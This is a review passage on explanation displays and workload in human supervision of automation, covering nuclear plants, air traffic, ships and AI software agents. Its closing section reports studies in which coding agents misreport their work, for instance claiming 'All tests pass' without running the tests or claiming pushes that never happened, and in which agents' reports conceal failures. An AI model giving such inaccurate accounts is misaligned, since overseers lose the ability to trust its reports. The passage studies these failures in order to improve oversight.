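The information bottleneck method turns this choice into a mathematical problem. Sanneman, Tucker and Shah (2023), in *An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff in Human-Centered Explainable AI*, used it to generate simplified explanations of what an AI system values. The method looks for the simplified version that maximises

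I(Y;Z) − β I(X;Z)

X is the full detail, Y is what the person needs to know, and Z is the simplified version on the screen. I is mutual information, the number of bits of information one variable provides about another, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. I(X;Z) is the display's complexity, or how much of the original detail it keeps. I(Y;Z) is its informativeness, or how much it conveys of what the person needs to know. β sets how heavily complexity is penalized, so a higher β produces a simpler display.

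Suppose a map has eight sectors, four of them dangerous, with two of those in the east and two in the west. The robot is equally likely to enter any sector, and the operator only needs to know whether the one it enters is dangerous.

| Colouring of the map | Complexity | Informativeness | Result with β = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One colour for the whole map | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 |
| A different colour for every sector, with a legend | 3 bits | 1 bit | 0.4 |
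| One colour for safe sectors and one for dangerous ones | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0.8 |
| One colour for the east and one for the west | 1 bit | 0 bits | −0.2 |

Colouring the sectors by danger is the best choice because it removes two bits of detail without losing anything the operator needs. The last row has the same complexity but is useless, so a designer cannot judge a simplification just by counting colours.

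Informativeness does not distinguish between small and large mistakes, so Sanneman and colleagues measured distortion instead. This is the average squared error of the best guess that a person could make from the display:

D = average of (best guess − true value)²

If a display uses one colour for routes of 20 and 22 minutes, the best guess for both is 21 and the distortion is 1. If the routes take 20 and 60 minutes, the best guess is 40 and the distortion is 400.

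In the first of two online experiments, the team analysed data from 45 participants, who had to find a path through a grid of 25 squares. Each square had a value between −1 and 1, and a heat map grouped the squares into one to eight regions. Some heat maps grouped squares by similar value, while others grouped them by position in the grid, which gave displays of similar complexity but higher distortion. Participants ranked features by importance, chose the best path and filled in the NASA-TLX. They did this for one grid whose values fell gradually with distance from the best square and another whose values were random.

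As distortion rose, understanding fell sharply and people chose worse paths. The correlation between distortion and correct ranking was −0.97 in the gradual grid and −0.83 in the random one. Workload rose with complexity, but less consistently. The correlation was 0.53 in the random grid and a non-significant 0.23 in the gradual one. The increase in workload was significant when the team analysed both grids together and allowed for differences between people. Similar values may be easier to take in when they are next to each other than when they are scattered, even if the number of bits is the same.

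The second experiment, again with usable data from 45 people, replaced the grid positions with colours whose value depended on how much blue they contained. Workload again rose with complexity in the combined analysis, but lower distortion no longer led to significantly better paths. Sanneman and colleagues suggest this was because some people found the best path by guessing, and because the explanation was no longer on the grid where people had to choose a path. Participants had to learn from a separate heat map which colours were valuable and then apply this to the grid.

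This is suggestive evidence for putting an explanation where people use it, but the two experiments also differed in the task itself. If the extra step of transferring information to the grid had added much workload, workload should have risen more steeply with complexity in the colour experiment. The estimated increase per unit of complexity was 39 points in the colour experiment and 34 in the grid experiment, and the team did not test this small difference. Estimated workload at zero complexity was already about twice as high in the colour experiment. The heat map's position cannot explain that difference, because a heat map with zero complexity contains nothing to transfer.

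The method also helps to explain the pop-up windows in the swarm experiment, where X would be the positions and states of 800 drones and Y would include how strongly each group supported each site. The group symbols removed most of X, but they also removed part of Y, because exact numbers are hard to read from brightness and a site symbol did not show which groups supported it. Operators opened windows to find the missing information. Adding the supporting groups to the site symbols, as Roundtree and colleagues propose, would make the symbols more complex but might reduce the total amount people have to read.

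Sanneman and colleagues propose that a designer decide how much workload is acceptable, find the corresponding complexity, and then minimise distortion at that level. This works only if complexity predicts workload. In their experiments, people had no other source for the information the heat map left out, so with a single region they could only guess, which takes little effort. But in the two-vehicle task, a simpler display leaves the operator more to calculate, and the complexity measure does not include that extra work.

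The designer also has to know in advance what the operator needs. Sanneman and colleagues could calculate distortion because they knew the true value of every square. A real agent's values may be wrong or incomplete, as in the base-defence experiments. A display that kept only what the agent rated as important could remove the detail that would have revealed the mistake. To avoid this, the designer would have to include the agent's possible errors in what the operator needs to know, and accept a more complex display.

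## Nuclear control rooms and other professional workplaces

A nuclear plant contains many small automatic devices that act without a command from the control room. Jamieson and Skraaning (2018), in *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, describe five kinds. Interlocks block certain actions in safety-critical situations. Controllers regulate quantities such as temperature and pressure. Limitations keep operating values within set bounds, and protections do the same for values that matter to safety. Programs switch groups of components on or off in a fixed order.

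These devices can hide a fault by correcting for it. *Operator Performance in Highly Automated Nuclear Plants* (Skraaning, 2024) lists this among the ways automation can fail. Suppose a tank starts to leak and its controller opens the feed valve from 40% to 70%. The water level stays the same, so nothing looks wrong. An operator could discover the leak by comparing the flow into the tank with the flow out, but has no reason to do so. If the display shows the controller's correction beside the valve, the operator has a reason to look and doesn't have to infer what the automation is doing from its effects. This differs from the two-vehicle task, where the display saved arithmetic.

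### Automatic activity beside the equipment

Skraaning and Jamieson tested such displays in the first two experiments of *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (published online in 2019). Licensed crews had to operate a plant and respond to problems in a full-scope simulator, which reproduces the whole plant instead of a single task.

According to van de Merwe and colleagues, the transparent interface showed automatic activity next to the components on the plant displays. It also had dedicated displays for following controllers and programs in detail, and gave verbal feedback on what the automation was doing. Crews using it responded faster to minor and major upsets, detected more process deviations and achieved more of their goals, such as completing every step of a start-up. They also reported lower workload.

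The workload measure was the Perceived Task Complexity scale, which is narrower than the NASA-TLX. A task can seem less complex and still be hurried or frustrating. But perceived complexity should fall if crews no longer have to infer what the automation is doing, so the result fits the idea of offloading.

In the first experiment, the feedback covered which equipment had failed but not why, and crews rated their situation awareness no higher than with the traditional interface. In the second, operators reported better awareness when the feedback included the cause than when it covered only the behaviour or when there was no verbal feedback. This suggests that the content of the messages mattered, wherever they appeared. However, operators rated their own awareness, and van de Merwe and colleagues note that such ratings may reflect confidence more than awareness.

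An older report, *Human-centered automation experimental studies of two human-machine interface designs* (Britt, Skjerve and colleagues, 2002), makes the first experiment look less successful. It describes two experiments at the Halden Reactor Project in Norway that appear to be the same ones. Licensed operators dealt with two types of automation malfunction. One interface gave them graphical and verbal feedback about the automatic system, and the other left them to infer its activity. The first experiment found no clear effect on the joint performance of operators and automation, but it showed that the interface needed specific changes. The second found a clear effect on joint performance.

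The Halden researchers later reanalysed their simulator experiments from 1997 to 2010, so the more favourable account of the first experiment may come from different measures or statistics. If these are the same experiments, the strongest evidence for the transparent interface comes from the second one, after the first had shown the interface's weaknesses. Displaying the automation's activity was apparently not enough by itself.

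### A plant-wide agent on separate displays

In the third experiment, an automated agent carried out the procedures for starting the plant from cold. The crew monitored the agent and intervened when it was interrupted. Without the transparent displays, crews had to work out the state of the start-up from the plant's process values. In the transparent condition, crews had the same information plus dedicated displays showing which part of the sequence the agent was executing, its alerts, its upcoming actions and a history of its actions.

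| | Experiments 1 and 2 | Experiment 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Automation | Separate devices acting on parts of the plant | One agent running procedures across the plant |
| Crew's main job | Operating the plant and responding to upsets | Monitoring the agent and intervening |
| Position of the added information | Beside components, on some dedicated displays and in verbal feedback | On dedicated displays |
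| Perceived workload | Lower | No difference |
| Situation awareness | No difference in the first, higher in the second | No difference |
| Detection of process deviations | Better | Worse |
| Checks of system information | Better | Worse |
| Achievement of goals | Better | No difference |

The nuclear crews made fewer checks and also detected fewer deviations, so they probably needed at least some of the checks they skipped. In another experiment in the review by van de Merwe and colleagues, airline pilots acted as ground operators and evaluated an automated planner's suggestions for diverting flights. They too verified the plans less when the planner was more transparent. Fewer checks are a benefit if the pilots still notice an unsuitable airport.

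The unchanged workload is therefore less reassuring than it looks. If the crews checked the plant less but found the work just as demanding, the effort they saved probably went into following the agent. They do not seem to have noticed this trade-off, as they rated their performance about the same with both interfaces.

The workload measure may also have missed a real change. Jamieson and Skraaning review a 2002 experiment that varied how much of a procedure a computer carried out. Measured workload did not differ between these levels of automation, and the original report concluded that detecting the effects of procedure automation would require more sensitive measures. The participants were mostly engineers who worked alone, so the results are only a rough guide to what licensed crews would report.

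### Why the experiments do not isolate the layout

Each experiment in the table compared crews with and without the added agent information. None gave crews the same information in two different places, so the results don't establish that agent information lowers workload when it is beside the equipment but not when it is on a separate screen. Such an effect would agree with the proximity compatibility principle, since operators need to relate the automation's activity to the equipment it affects.

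Suppose workload fell by 6 points on a 100-point scale with the displays for individual devices and did not fall with the displays for the agent. The separate screen could explain the whole difference, but so could the possibility that information about the agent saves no effort wherever it is shown. Comparing the two results cannot distinguish these explanations, because the displays differed in both the position of the information and the automation it described.

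The crew's job also changed from operating the plant to supervising a start-up. Operators already have to look at a valve, so reading information beside it takes little extra time. But a crew supervising a start-up has to follow actions in many parts of the plant, and no single component is the obvious place to show a history of them.

The earlier interfaces weren't purely integrated either. They included dedicated displays for controllers and programs, and some of the benefit may have come from these displays and from the verbal feedback. Operators who hear a message instead of reading it can keep their eyes on the plant, regardless of how the screen is arranged.

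Jamieson and Skraaning describe a 2009 simulator experiment that appears to be the third one and differs in further ways. The agent took the plant from cold to 50% reactor power and did basic monitoring for deviations. The crews were unfamiliar with automation that actively controlled a whole plant, so they had to learn how it behaved as well as how to read its displays. The experimenters also varied the staffing for several reactor units, the overview displays and the complexity of the scenarios. If they balanced these factors across the two transparency conditions, the factors would not bias the comparison but could still make a modest effect harder to detect.

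Such confounding is hard to avoid in realistic simulators, and it can make the cause of a result difficult to identify. In a 1998 study at Halden, the experimenters deliberately linked the level of automation to the scenario because they believed the two were inseparable in real work. Two process experts and a nuclear engineer developed six scenarios and classified each by its level of automation. When Jamieson and Skraaning tried to confirm the classifications from simulator records, the result depended on what they counted. They could compare how often automatic devices acted with how often people replaced them, or compare how long each was active, and could justify almost any classification.

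### Capacity, distraction or the wrong information

Van de Merwe and colleagues suggest that the crews in the third experiment may not have had enough capacity to monitor both the plant and the agent. The crews could have been overloaded even though their reported workload did not change, because people can keep their workload steady by doing less, and these crews did check the plant less. If capacity was the problem, assigning a second operator to watch the agent should restore the lost detections, even if the displays stay where they were.

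The reviewers also propose that the separate interface drew the crews' attention. An alert or a changing list may draw their eyes when they should be watching the plant. This differs from a lack of capacity, because a crew with plenty of time could still look in the wrong place. In the Army experiment by Vogl and colleagues, aviators similarly looked back at two of their tasks less often when an automation panel was visible. Eye tracking in the control room could test this explanation. If it is right, crews should miss deviations mainly while looking at the agent's displays, and should miss fewer if the same information appears on the plant diagram.

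Skraaning and Jamieson caution against extending the transparency principle from individual devices to agents, which may require different information. For a controller, a valve position and a target value may be enough. But a procedure agent can carry out every step correctly and still be following the wrong procedure for the state of the plant. A list of its completed and planned actions may not show which conditions would make the procedure inappropriate.

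In *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency in the Operation of Nuclear Plants*, Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe (2020) treat what operators need to know about computerised procedures as an open question. The software can track the current step, verify that an operator has selected the correct component and make calculations, and operators might or might not want to follow this work. The SAT model is of limited help in deciding what to show them because designers apply its levels inconsistently, and Skraaning and colleagues consider it premature to call the model validated.

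Poorly chosen information would explain why the displays did not help, but it doesn't easily explain why crews detected fewer deviations with the displays than without them, since crews could have ignored useless displays. The displays must have taken time or attention away from the plant, or made crews feel that checking was less necessary. Limited capacity and distraction explain the loss more directly, while the wrong information may explain why no benefit offset it. The agent's control of the plant cannot be the whole cause, because the agent was in control in both conditions.

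In the 2009 experiment, analysts searched the performance data, videos and interviews for moments when crews had lost track of what the automation was doing. They identified 17 probable cases and had specialists examine them. Jamieson and Skraaning conclude that the decline in performance that theory predicts under such extensive automation did not appear.

An experimenter could separate the remaining explanations by giving crews the same procedure agent in two layouts, one with the list of steps on its own screen and one with the current and next steps marked on the plant diagram, beside the pumps and valves involved. The wording and alerts would be identical. If detection recovered with the second layout, the separate screen would be at least part of the cause. If it did not, designers would do better to change what the displays show than to move them.

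The Halden group's newer experiments instead examine failures of automation. They test individual operators on a small modular reactor simulator with its supplied interface. In the scenarios, the automation may pursue its goals without detecting a fault in the plant, or two automatic systems may work against each other. Skraaning's stated aim is to learn how such failures affect operators and to test ways of supporting them. The position of agent information would matter most in these situations, because the operator has to compare the automation's activity with the condition of the plant.

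### Leaving automation off the screen

If crews have trouble watching both the plant and its automation, designers might choose to show less. Skraaning and colleagues consider letting fail-safe automation run unseen in the background to free operators' capacity. This may be reasonable for an interlock that only prevents a dangerous action and cannot itself cause harm, because the operator loses very little by not watching it.

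The same report uses the Boeing 737 MAX accidents as a warning. The aircraft had an automatic function called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). Correspondence between the developers and the regulator indicates that they intentionally kept it invisible to pilots. Skraaning later argued that the automation worked as designed but became uncontrollable when it received unreliable input.

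A hidden system gives the operator nothing extra to read during normal operation. When it fails, however, the operator has to discover that it exists, work out what it is doing and find a way to stop it, perhaps within seconds. An average workload rating from uneventful flights would include the reduced reading but not this emergency work. Showing less information is therefore safest where the automation cannot turn a bad sensor reading into a dangerous action, which is a much stricter condition than being reliable on most days.

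### Air traffic advisories

Air traffic controllers monitor traffic on a radar display, much as nuclear operators monitor a plant. When two aircraft are on course to come too close, a decision aid can issue a resolution advisory, such as a new heading for one of them. The controller has to judge whether the new course solves the conflict without creating another. An integrated display suits this task because it can show the proposed course and the other aircraft together.

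In *Effects of transparency on the acceptance of automated resolution advisories*, Goritzlehner, Borst and colleagues (2014) were interested in giving automation more authority to lower air traffic controllers' workload and let them handle more traffic. The review by van de Merwe and colleagues describes an experiment that must be this one. Participants played the role of controller and accepted or rejected advisories, and with more transparency there were fewer conflicts over the distance between aircraft. The reviewers do not list it among the studies with expert participants, so the result is weak evidence of how professional controllers would react.

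A later experiment had a less favourable outcome. *Effect of ATC Automation Transparency on Acceptance of Resolution Advisories* (2019) compared groups with different levels of transparency. All participants could preview an advisory and compare it with their own solution. Workload, frustration and acceptance of the advisories did not differ significantly between the groups. The group with the more explicit explanations received more short-term collision alerts, and its automation was active for longer.

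The group with more alerts may have spent time on the explanations while a conflict developed. It may also have happened to contain less skilled participants, or its members may have waited longer before acting because they trusted the automation to help. The unchanged workload does not rule out any of these possibilities. Neither group made full use of the preview, just as people in the two-vehicle experiments did not always use the information available to them, so the display may have saved less effort than it could have.

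Hilburn, Cocchioni and Bonelli tried to make advice easier to evaluate in a different way, by building a machine-learning aid that could adapt its advisories to how an individual controller resolves conflicts. They tested it in simulations with 34 controllers. The project's trials presented advisories as a plain vector, a more detailed diagram, or the diagram with text. The degree of personalisation affected how the controllers resolved conflicts and responded to the advisories.

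Personalisation might reduce workload without adding anything to the screen. If a controller usually turns the faster aircraft behind the slower one, an advisory to do the same needs little explanation. Van de Merwe and colleagues cite research in which people accepted such familiar solutions more often and responded to them faster. But the aid may also reproduce the controller's poor habits, and controllers are less likely to question mistakes that resemble their own. Acceptance is therefore a weak measure of success. In 2017, Borst and colleagues studied the harder problem of helping controllers diagnose faults in automated advice. Fault diagnosis is a better test of whether an explanation supports judgment.

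None of these comparisons shows whether integrating the explanation into the display helps. The experiments varied the amount of explanation, its form, or how closely the advice matched the controller's own style. To isolate the effect of position, an experimenter would have to draw the explanation around the aircraft for some controllers and put the same explanation in a side panel for others.

### Ship collision avoidance

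Autonomous ships raise a similar problem for a supervisor on shore. Van de Merwe's *Operationalising Automation Transparency for Maritime Collision Avoidance* considers an operator who monitors a ship from a remote-control position and takes over when necessary. Navigators on board now judge the risk of collision themselves, but a remote supervisor has to judge whether the ship's system has assessed it correctly.

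Suppose the ship is heading north at 12 knots and another vessel five nautical miles ahead is heading south at 8 knots on the same line. They approach each other at 20 knots and would meet in 15 minutes. This is quick to calculate, but when a vessel is crossing at an angle, the supervisor must judge direction as well as speed, and there may be six vessels in view. The supervisor must also consider which ship has to give way under the international collision regulations, and whether turning away from one vessel would take the ship towards another.

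Presentation slides by van de Merwe (2023) divide the system's information into four parts, corresponding to the stages of its work:

| Stage | Information for the supervisor | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Condition detection | Detected objects | Has the system missed a vessel? |
| Condition analysis | Picture of the risks | Does it see which vessel is dangerous? |
| Action planning | Planned actions | Will the manoeuvre work? |
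| Action control | Execution of the action | Is the ship doing what the system planned? |

On an electronic chart, a frame could mark each detected vessel, a colour could show the collision risk and a line could show the planned course. The supervisor would see whether the line passes clear of the other vessels. If the plan appeared in a separate window as a new heading, the supervisor would have to imagine that line on the chart. The integrated version should save the most effort in busy waters, where there are more vessels to keep in mind, but the extra frames and colours would also create the most clutter there.

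*Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, van de Merwe's thesis, describes how the display was developed. Observations and interviews with 11 navigators established what they need to know to avoid collisions under the regulations. Van de Merwe then adapted a model of human information processing to organise this information and developed the interface in workshops with five navigators. This at least partly addresses the difficulty in the third nuclear experiment, because the navigators' decisions guided what the display showed.

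In the resulting experiment, *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Task Performance*, van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues asked 34 navigators to interpret information from an autonomous system for avoiding collisions and groundings. Including complexity as well as transparency is useful for studying workload. If the display mainly saves calculation, it should help more in complex situations, but if reading it is the greater burden, a full display should be harder to use in them.

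Like the air traffic studies, this design compares more information with less. A fuller chart could lower workload because of the added information or because that information appears where it applies on the chart. Separating these effects would require another group of navigators who see the same risks and planned manoeuvres listed beside the chart.

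## Checking the work of AI software agents

Navigators and plant operators watch automation as it works, but someone who gives a task to an AI software agent usually does something else and checks the result afterwards. By then, the agent may have searched a dozen web pages or edited twenty files. Delegating saves effort only if checking the result is easier than doing the task oneself.

The volume of agents' work is already a problem for programmers. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, by mid-2026 the coding agent Claude Code was making 2.6 million public commits (saved changes to software) a week on GitHub, a code-hosting site. At Anthropic, which develops Claude Code, human code review had become the bottleneck.

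### What people see when they check

These agents run on a language model, a program that generates text, and work in steps. At each step, the model receives information such as the contents of a web page, writes out its reasoning about what to do next, and issues a tool call. A tool call is an instruction to another program, for instance to click a button, run a search or execute a command.

Zhang, Hwang and Nam (2026), in *HANSEL*, give the example of asking an agent to find the cheapest student apartment in Detroit on a rental site. The agent has to search for the city, apply a student filter, sort by price and return the first result. A user who receives only an address cannot tell whether the agent did all of this, but can check the trace, which contains the agent's reasoning and tool calls and often screenshots. Two researchers on the team went through 96 traces to see how much of each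 one a person needs to verify the answer. The agents took about 12 steps and visited five web pages per task, but a person needed only about three of the steps and two of the pages.

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) studied Magentic-UI, a Microsoft interface for agents that operate a web browser. One side of the screen shows the agent's plan, a description of every action, a summary of each group of actions and a final answer. The other side shows the browser and a series of screenshots. Clicking an icon next to an action opens the matching screenshot.

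Designers decided what the displays showed in the earlier experiments on vehicles and control rooms, but a software agent writes much of its own display. The surrounding software records the tool calls and takes the screenshots, while the agent writes the reasoning, the summaries and the final report. Someone who reads only what the agent writes has no independent evidence of what it did. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research in which agents' reasoning did not reflect what drove their actions and their reports concealed failures.

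### Raw reasoning and more readable versions

Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, measured how demanding reasoning traces are to read. They recruited 100 people online and split them into four groups of 25, each of which read a different kind of trace. One group read the raw reasoning of DeepSeek R1, a language model that writes out long chains of thought before it answers. Another read summaries of that reasoning in under 100 words, and a third read explanations that a second model wrote afterwards. The last group read verified traces, which a conventional program assembled from the relevant facts.

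Each participant read five questions about events in people's lives, with the model's answers and the traces. They rated each trace from 1 to 5, and at the end they answered three NASA-TLX questions on the same scale.

| Trace | Mental demand | Frustration | "I could follow each step" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw reasoning | 4.65 | 4.58 | 3.46 |
| Summary | 2.87 | 2.04 | 4.54 |
| Later explanation | 2.92 | 2.42 | 4.28 |
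| Verified trace | 2.31 | 2.42 | 4.84 |

Raw reasoning also scored worst on effort, while the other three kinds of trace averaged between 2.2 and 2.9. Raw reasoning differed significantly from every alternative in effort and frustration, but in mental demand it differed significantly only from the verified traces.

The published figures for mental demand are inconsistent. With 25 people per group, a gap of 1.7 points between raw reasoning and the explanations should easily have been significant with one score so close to the top of the scale. Bhambri and colleagues also call the ratings medians, although the median of 25 whole numbers is always a whole number. The direction of the results is plausible, but the exact sizes of the differences are uncertain.

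The experiment shows that people find raw reasoning harder to read than a tidied version. It does not measure how much workload a reasoning trace adds, because no group saw the answers alone. Participants also did not have to find errors, so a summary could have scored well even if it left out the one sentence that revealed a mistake. Length probably explains part of the difference, as with the track robot's longer messages.

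Bhambri and colleagues also trained four smaller models on the different kinds of trace, and three of the four became most accurate with the raw ones. The text that helps a model learn is evidently different from the text that helps a person follow its reasoning, and the team recommends generating explanations for users separately.

In *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Schröppel (2026) had a model structure its reasoning for readers as it solved mathematical word problems. The model wrote self-contained steps with labels for the goal, the premises and the result, and users could click to see which steps depended on one another. The 80 participants, who judged either these solutions or ordinary ones, found the structured version easier to use (6.1 versus 5.7 out of 7). However, they judged 62% of solutions correctly with it, compared with 68% for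 ordinary reasoning, which was not a significant difference. The structured output was about three times as long, though this included labels for the software. Schröppel did not measure cognitive load, and ease of use is a poor substitute for it, since a pleasant display can still take a lot of work to read.

### Small errors in long traces

In the first of three studies by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, twelve employees of a large technology company used Magentic-UI for three tasks at the same time. They had the agent put a pizza in an online shopping cart, compile a list of tuna appetizers from a recipe site, and calculate how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium.

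Working together, participants and the agent got the pizza order wrong in one of nine completed attempts, the recipes wrong in five of ten, and the aquarium savings wrong in ten of twelve. In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Only three of those six participants noticed, and none of the three reached the correct answer.

Many participants concentrated on the final answer and opened the trace only if something looked wrong. This saves a lot of reading but can miss plausible errors, such as an invented ticket price. Reading the trace did not always expose errors either. In the failed pizza order, the participant believed a log entry showing that the agent had added three items to the cart, but the cart contained only two.

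The evidence that plain traces are cumbersome comes from participants' comments that the text and screenshots were repetitive and hard to return to after doing something else. The study did not test a shorter trace for comparison or use a workload scale.

### Flowcharts, citations and checklists

For the second study, the team built three kinds of summary by hand and asked twelve people, eight of them from the first study, to judge finished tasks. The flowchart showed the agent's main actions in order. The citation version was a short text in which each underlined phrase opened a screenshot. The specification listed what had to be true for the answer to be correct, followed by what the agent had assumed. For a museum membership, one assumption might be that the family would bring no guests. The full trace was available with all three.

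| Summary | Wrong answers judged correctly | Right answers judged correctly | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 9 of 23 | 11 of 12 | 391 seconds |
| Citation | 12 of 23 | 10 of 12 | 390 seconds |
| Specification | 15 of 23 | 12 of 12 | 525 seconds |

The counts follow from the published percentages. Each summary had its own three tasks, so the specification may have done best because its tasks had easier errors. The times include thinking aloud and typing a justification.

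The participants' explanations are more informative than the scores. People who accepted a wrong answer often wrote that the agent's process seemed reasonable. A flowchart encourages this judgment because it shows that the agent visited the right site and looked up a price, but not that it read the wrong row of the table. The specification directs attention to the result, but participants found it hard to connect with what the agent had done. They went back to the full trace eight times with the specification, four times with the flowchart and twice with the citations. They used the trace to find information missing from the compact display, as people used the pop-up windows in the swarm experiment.

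On average, participants liked the full trace least of the four displays. But those who also ranked the displays by how well they supported checking ranked the full trace first, because it had the most detail.

### Faster checks that missed as many errors

The third study tested a single interface that kept the full trace and added a guide to it. The guide listed the task's requirements and marked each with a green check mark if the agent had met it, a yellow question mark if the agent had left it unresolved, or a red cross if the agent had contradicted it. The agent's assumptions appeared below the requirements. Clicking any item scrolled to the relevant text and screenshot and highlighted them.

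Twelve new participants each judged four answers with this interface and four with the plain trace. Half of the answers were wrong. Participants had about five minutes per answer and could use a browser.

| | Plain trace | Trace with guide |
|---|---|---|
| All answers judged correctly | 35 of 48 | 37 of 48 |
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Time when catching a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
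| Time over all answers | 233 seconds | 221 seconds |
| Confidence when accepting a right answer, 1 to 7 | 5.0 | 4.7 |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer, 1 to 7 | 3.6 | 4.8 |

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report accuracy of 73% with the plain trace and 77% with the guide, and conclude that the guide made no meaningful difference. Counts reconstructed from the published percentages and averages show that people caught as many wrong answers with either display. The gain came entirely from two right answers that people had rejected with the plain trace.

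The evidence for faster checking is also limited. The 41-second saving applies only to the 13 errors that people caught with each display, and those errors may have differed between displays. The 95% confidence interval for the saving includes zero, and across all answers people were only about 5% faster. However, many participants repeated the task themselves in the browser, which could have hidden a larger benefit.

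The change in confidence may matter more, because doubt offers some protection even when a user has missed the error: the user can still look again or leave the answer unused. With the plain trace, people were 1.4 points more confident when they accepted a right answer than when they accepted a wrong one, but this difference disappeared with the guide. People accepted only 11 wrong answers with each display, so this finding needs replication.

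Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the green check marks contributed. The team had filled in the guide by hand from the agent's own trace, so a requirement got a check mark whenever the agent reported meeting it, even if it had not. The Recommender's bar graph had the same weakness, because it reproduced the aid's oversights. The check marks for the software agent also look like the results of an independent inspection.

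None of the three studies included a workload rating. Participants said the guide helped them navigate, but that they still had too much to verify and that the interface took time to learn.

### Evidence on live web pages

HANSEL, the system that Zhang and colleagues built, addresses a different source of extra work in checking. Many agents link to their sources, but a link often opens a page without the filters, search terms or sort order that the agent used, so the user has to redo the agent's steps to see the same result.

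HANSEL uses a language model to select the pages that the agent's answer relied on. HANSEL then reopens them in its own window, repeats the agent's clicks to restore the filters and marks the relevant details in red. Because the pages are live, a user who sees that the agent searched for apartments in Highland Park instead of Detroit can correct the city and get a new list without starting again.

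In a test on the 96 traces, HANSEL reduced the number of pages from 497 to 227, or by 54.3%. The published accuracy figures imply that it left out 29 of the 211 pages the researchers considered necessary, or about one in seven, and kept 45 unnecessary ones.

Fourteen people then checked eight answers, four of them wrong, alternating between HANSEL and an ordinary interface that showed the answer with links. If the agent was wrong, they had to supply the correct answer.

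| | Answer with links | HANSEL | Significant difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effort, 1 to 7 | 4.4 | 2.9 | Yes |
| Time | 168 seconds | 130 seconds | Yes |
| Correct answers submitted | 42 of 56 | 46 of 56 | No |
| Correct when the agent was wrong | 17 of 28 | 19 of 28 | Not tested separately |
| Confidence, 1 to 7 | 4.8 | 6.1 | Yes |

The effort and time figures cover only the tasks that participants got right, but the time saving was almost the same across all tasks. The screen recordings show that people took longer with the links because they kept switching between the agent's answer and a separate browser. One participant reproduced the agent's filters one by one. On the tasks they got right, people finished without leaving the interface in 23 of 46 cases with HANSEL and in 2 of 42 with the links.

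This is good evidence that HANSEL makes checking feel easier than working from links. It doesn't show that 54.3% less material lowers workload, because both interfaces also included the full step-by-step trace. Participants using HANSEL had more material available but needed to consult less of it. That fits the idea that integration of location saves effort, since the evidence appeared where people were already checking. But the benefit could also have come from HANSEL selecting the pages, restoring the filters or highlighting the details. Opening the same restored and highlighted pages in separate browser tabs would test the effect of location alone.

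The accuracy result is less conclusive, because four more correct answers out of 56 could easily be chance, and a study this small could also miss a modest loss of accuracy. Participants knew that a researcher was watching and that they were supposed to submit correct answers, so they probably checked more carefully than they would at work. With HANSEL, they still failed to correct 9 of the 28 wrong answers, yet felt considerably more confident. Zhang and colleagues observed that some participants mainly confirmed that the agent had taken the expected actions, without checking whether those actions were right.

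### What agents leave out of their reports

After a coding session, most users get a message in which the agent describes what it did, rather than an interface like HANSEL. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, compared such messages with the logs of 5,851 real coding sessions. In the typical session, the agent took 59 actions and made four claims in its report. On average, a report covered 9.4% of the agent's actions.

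This figure makes the reports seem worse than they are. The method matches each claim to at most one action, so a report with four claims can cover at most four of 59 actions. An accurate statement that the agent had updated twelve files would count as mentioning one action. A good report also leaves out routine steps such as opening a file to read it. Reports were only 1.6 percentage points less complete in sessions where the developer later changed or removed the agent's code.

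False statements are a more serious problem than brevity. One agent reported "All tests pass" when, according to the log, it had searched the test files without running them. Another reported pushing changes to the shared copy of the code when it had only checked their status. The researchers examined by hand 99 claims that simple matching rules had failed to link to an action, and found support in the log for 36. The sample was not representative, so this proportion cannot be applied to all claims. A language model that judged the same 99 claims accepted 66, so relying on another model to audit the report is risky.

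Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also tested whether reports resemble the agent's original plan more than its actions. They reduced the plan, the log and the report to sequences of action types and calculated

Drift = (LCS(R,P) − LCS(R,L)) / |R|

R is the report, P is the plan and L is the log. LCS is the length of the longest sequence of steps that two records share in the same order, and |R| is the number of steps in the report. Suppose an agent plans to read a file, edit it and run the tests, but skips the tests and reports that it edited and tested the file. Both reported steps are in the plan, but only the edit is in the log. The drift is (2 − 1) / 2, or 0.5, so the report is closer to the plan than to what the agent did.

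Drift was zero or below in about 61% of the sessions, but it rose as the agent departed further from its plan (a correlation of 0.55). Some of this rise follows from the definitions. If the log contains every planned step in order, it also contains everything the report shares with the plan, so drift cannot be positive. The correlation therefore overstates how strongly agents rewrite their history to fit their plans. Still, a reader most needs the log in the situation the example describes, and a report that follows the plan gives them no reason to open it.

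### Whether showing less is safe

These findings support a serious objection to compact displays. Leaving out information to lower workload may hide evidence of a mistake, and the user can't tell from the display that anything is missing. HANSEL's rules, for example, discard blocked pages and abandoned attempts. If an agent failed to open an aquarium's official price list and used a travel site instead, the user would see the travel site but might not learn of the failure.

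Missing information is hard to notice in any display. *VArify* (Lee, Lam and colleagues, 2026) describes a question-answering system for food scientists that retrieves facts from a database. When a user asked why spinach is good for gout, the system's table of looked-up terms contained gout but not spinach. The table showed the failure only to someone who looked for the missing row. Lee and colleagues conclude that users cannot verify information that is absent from both the retrieved evidence and their own knowledge.

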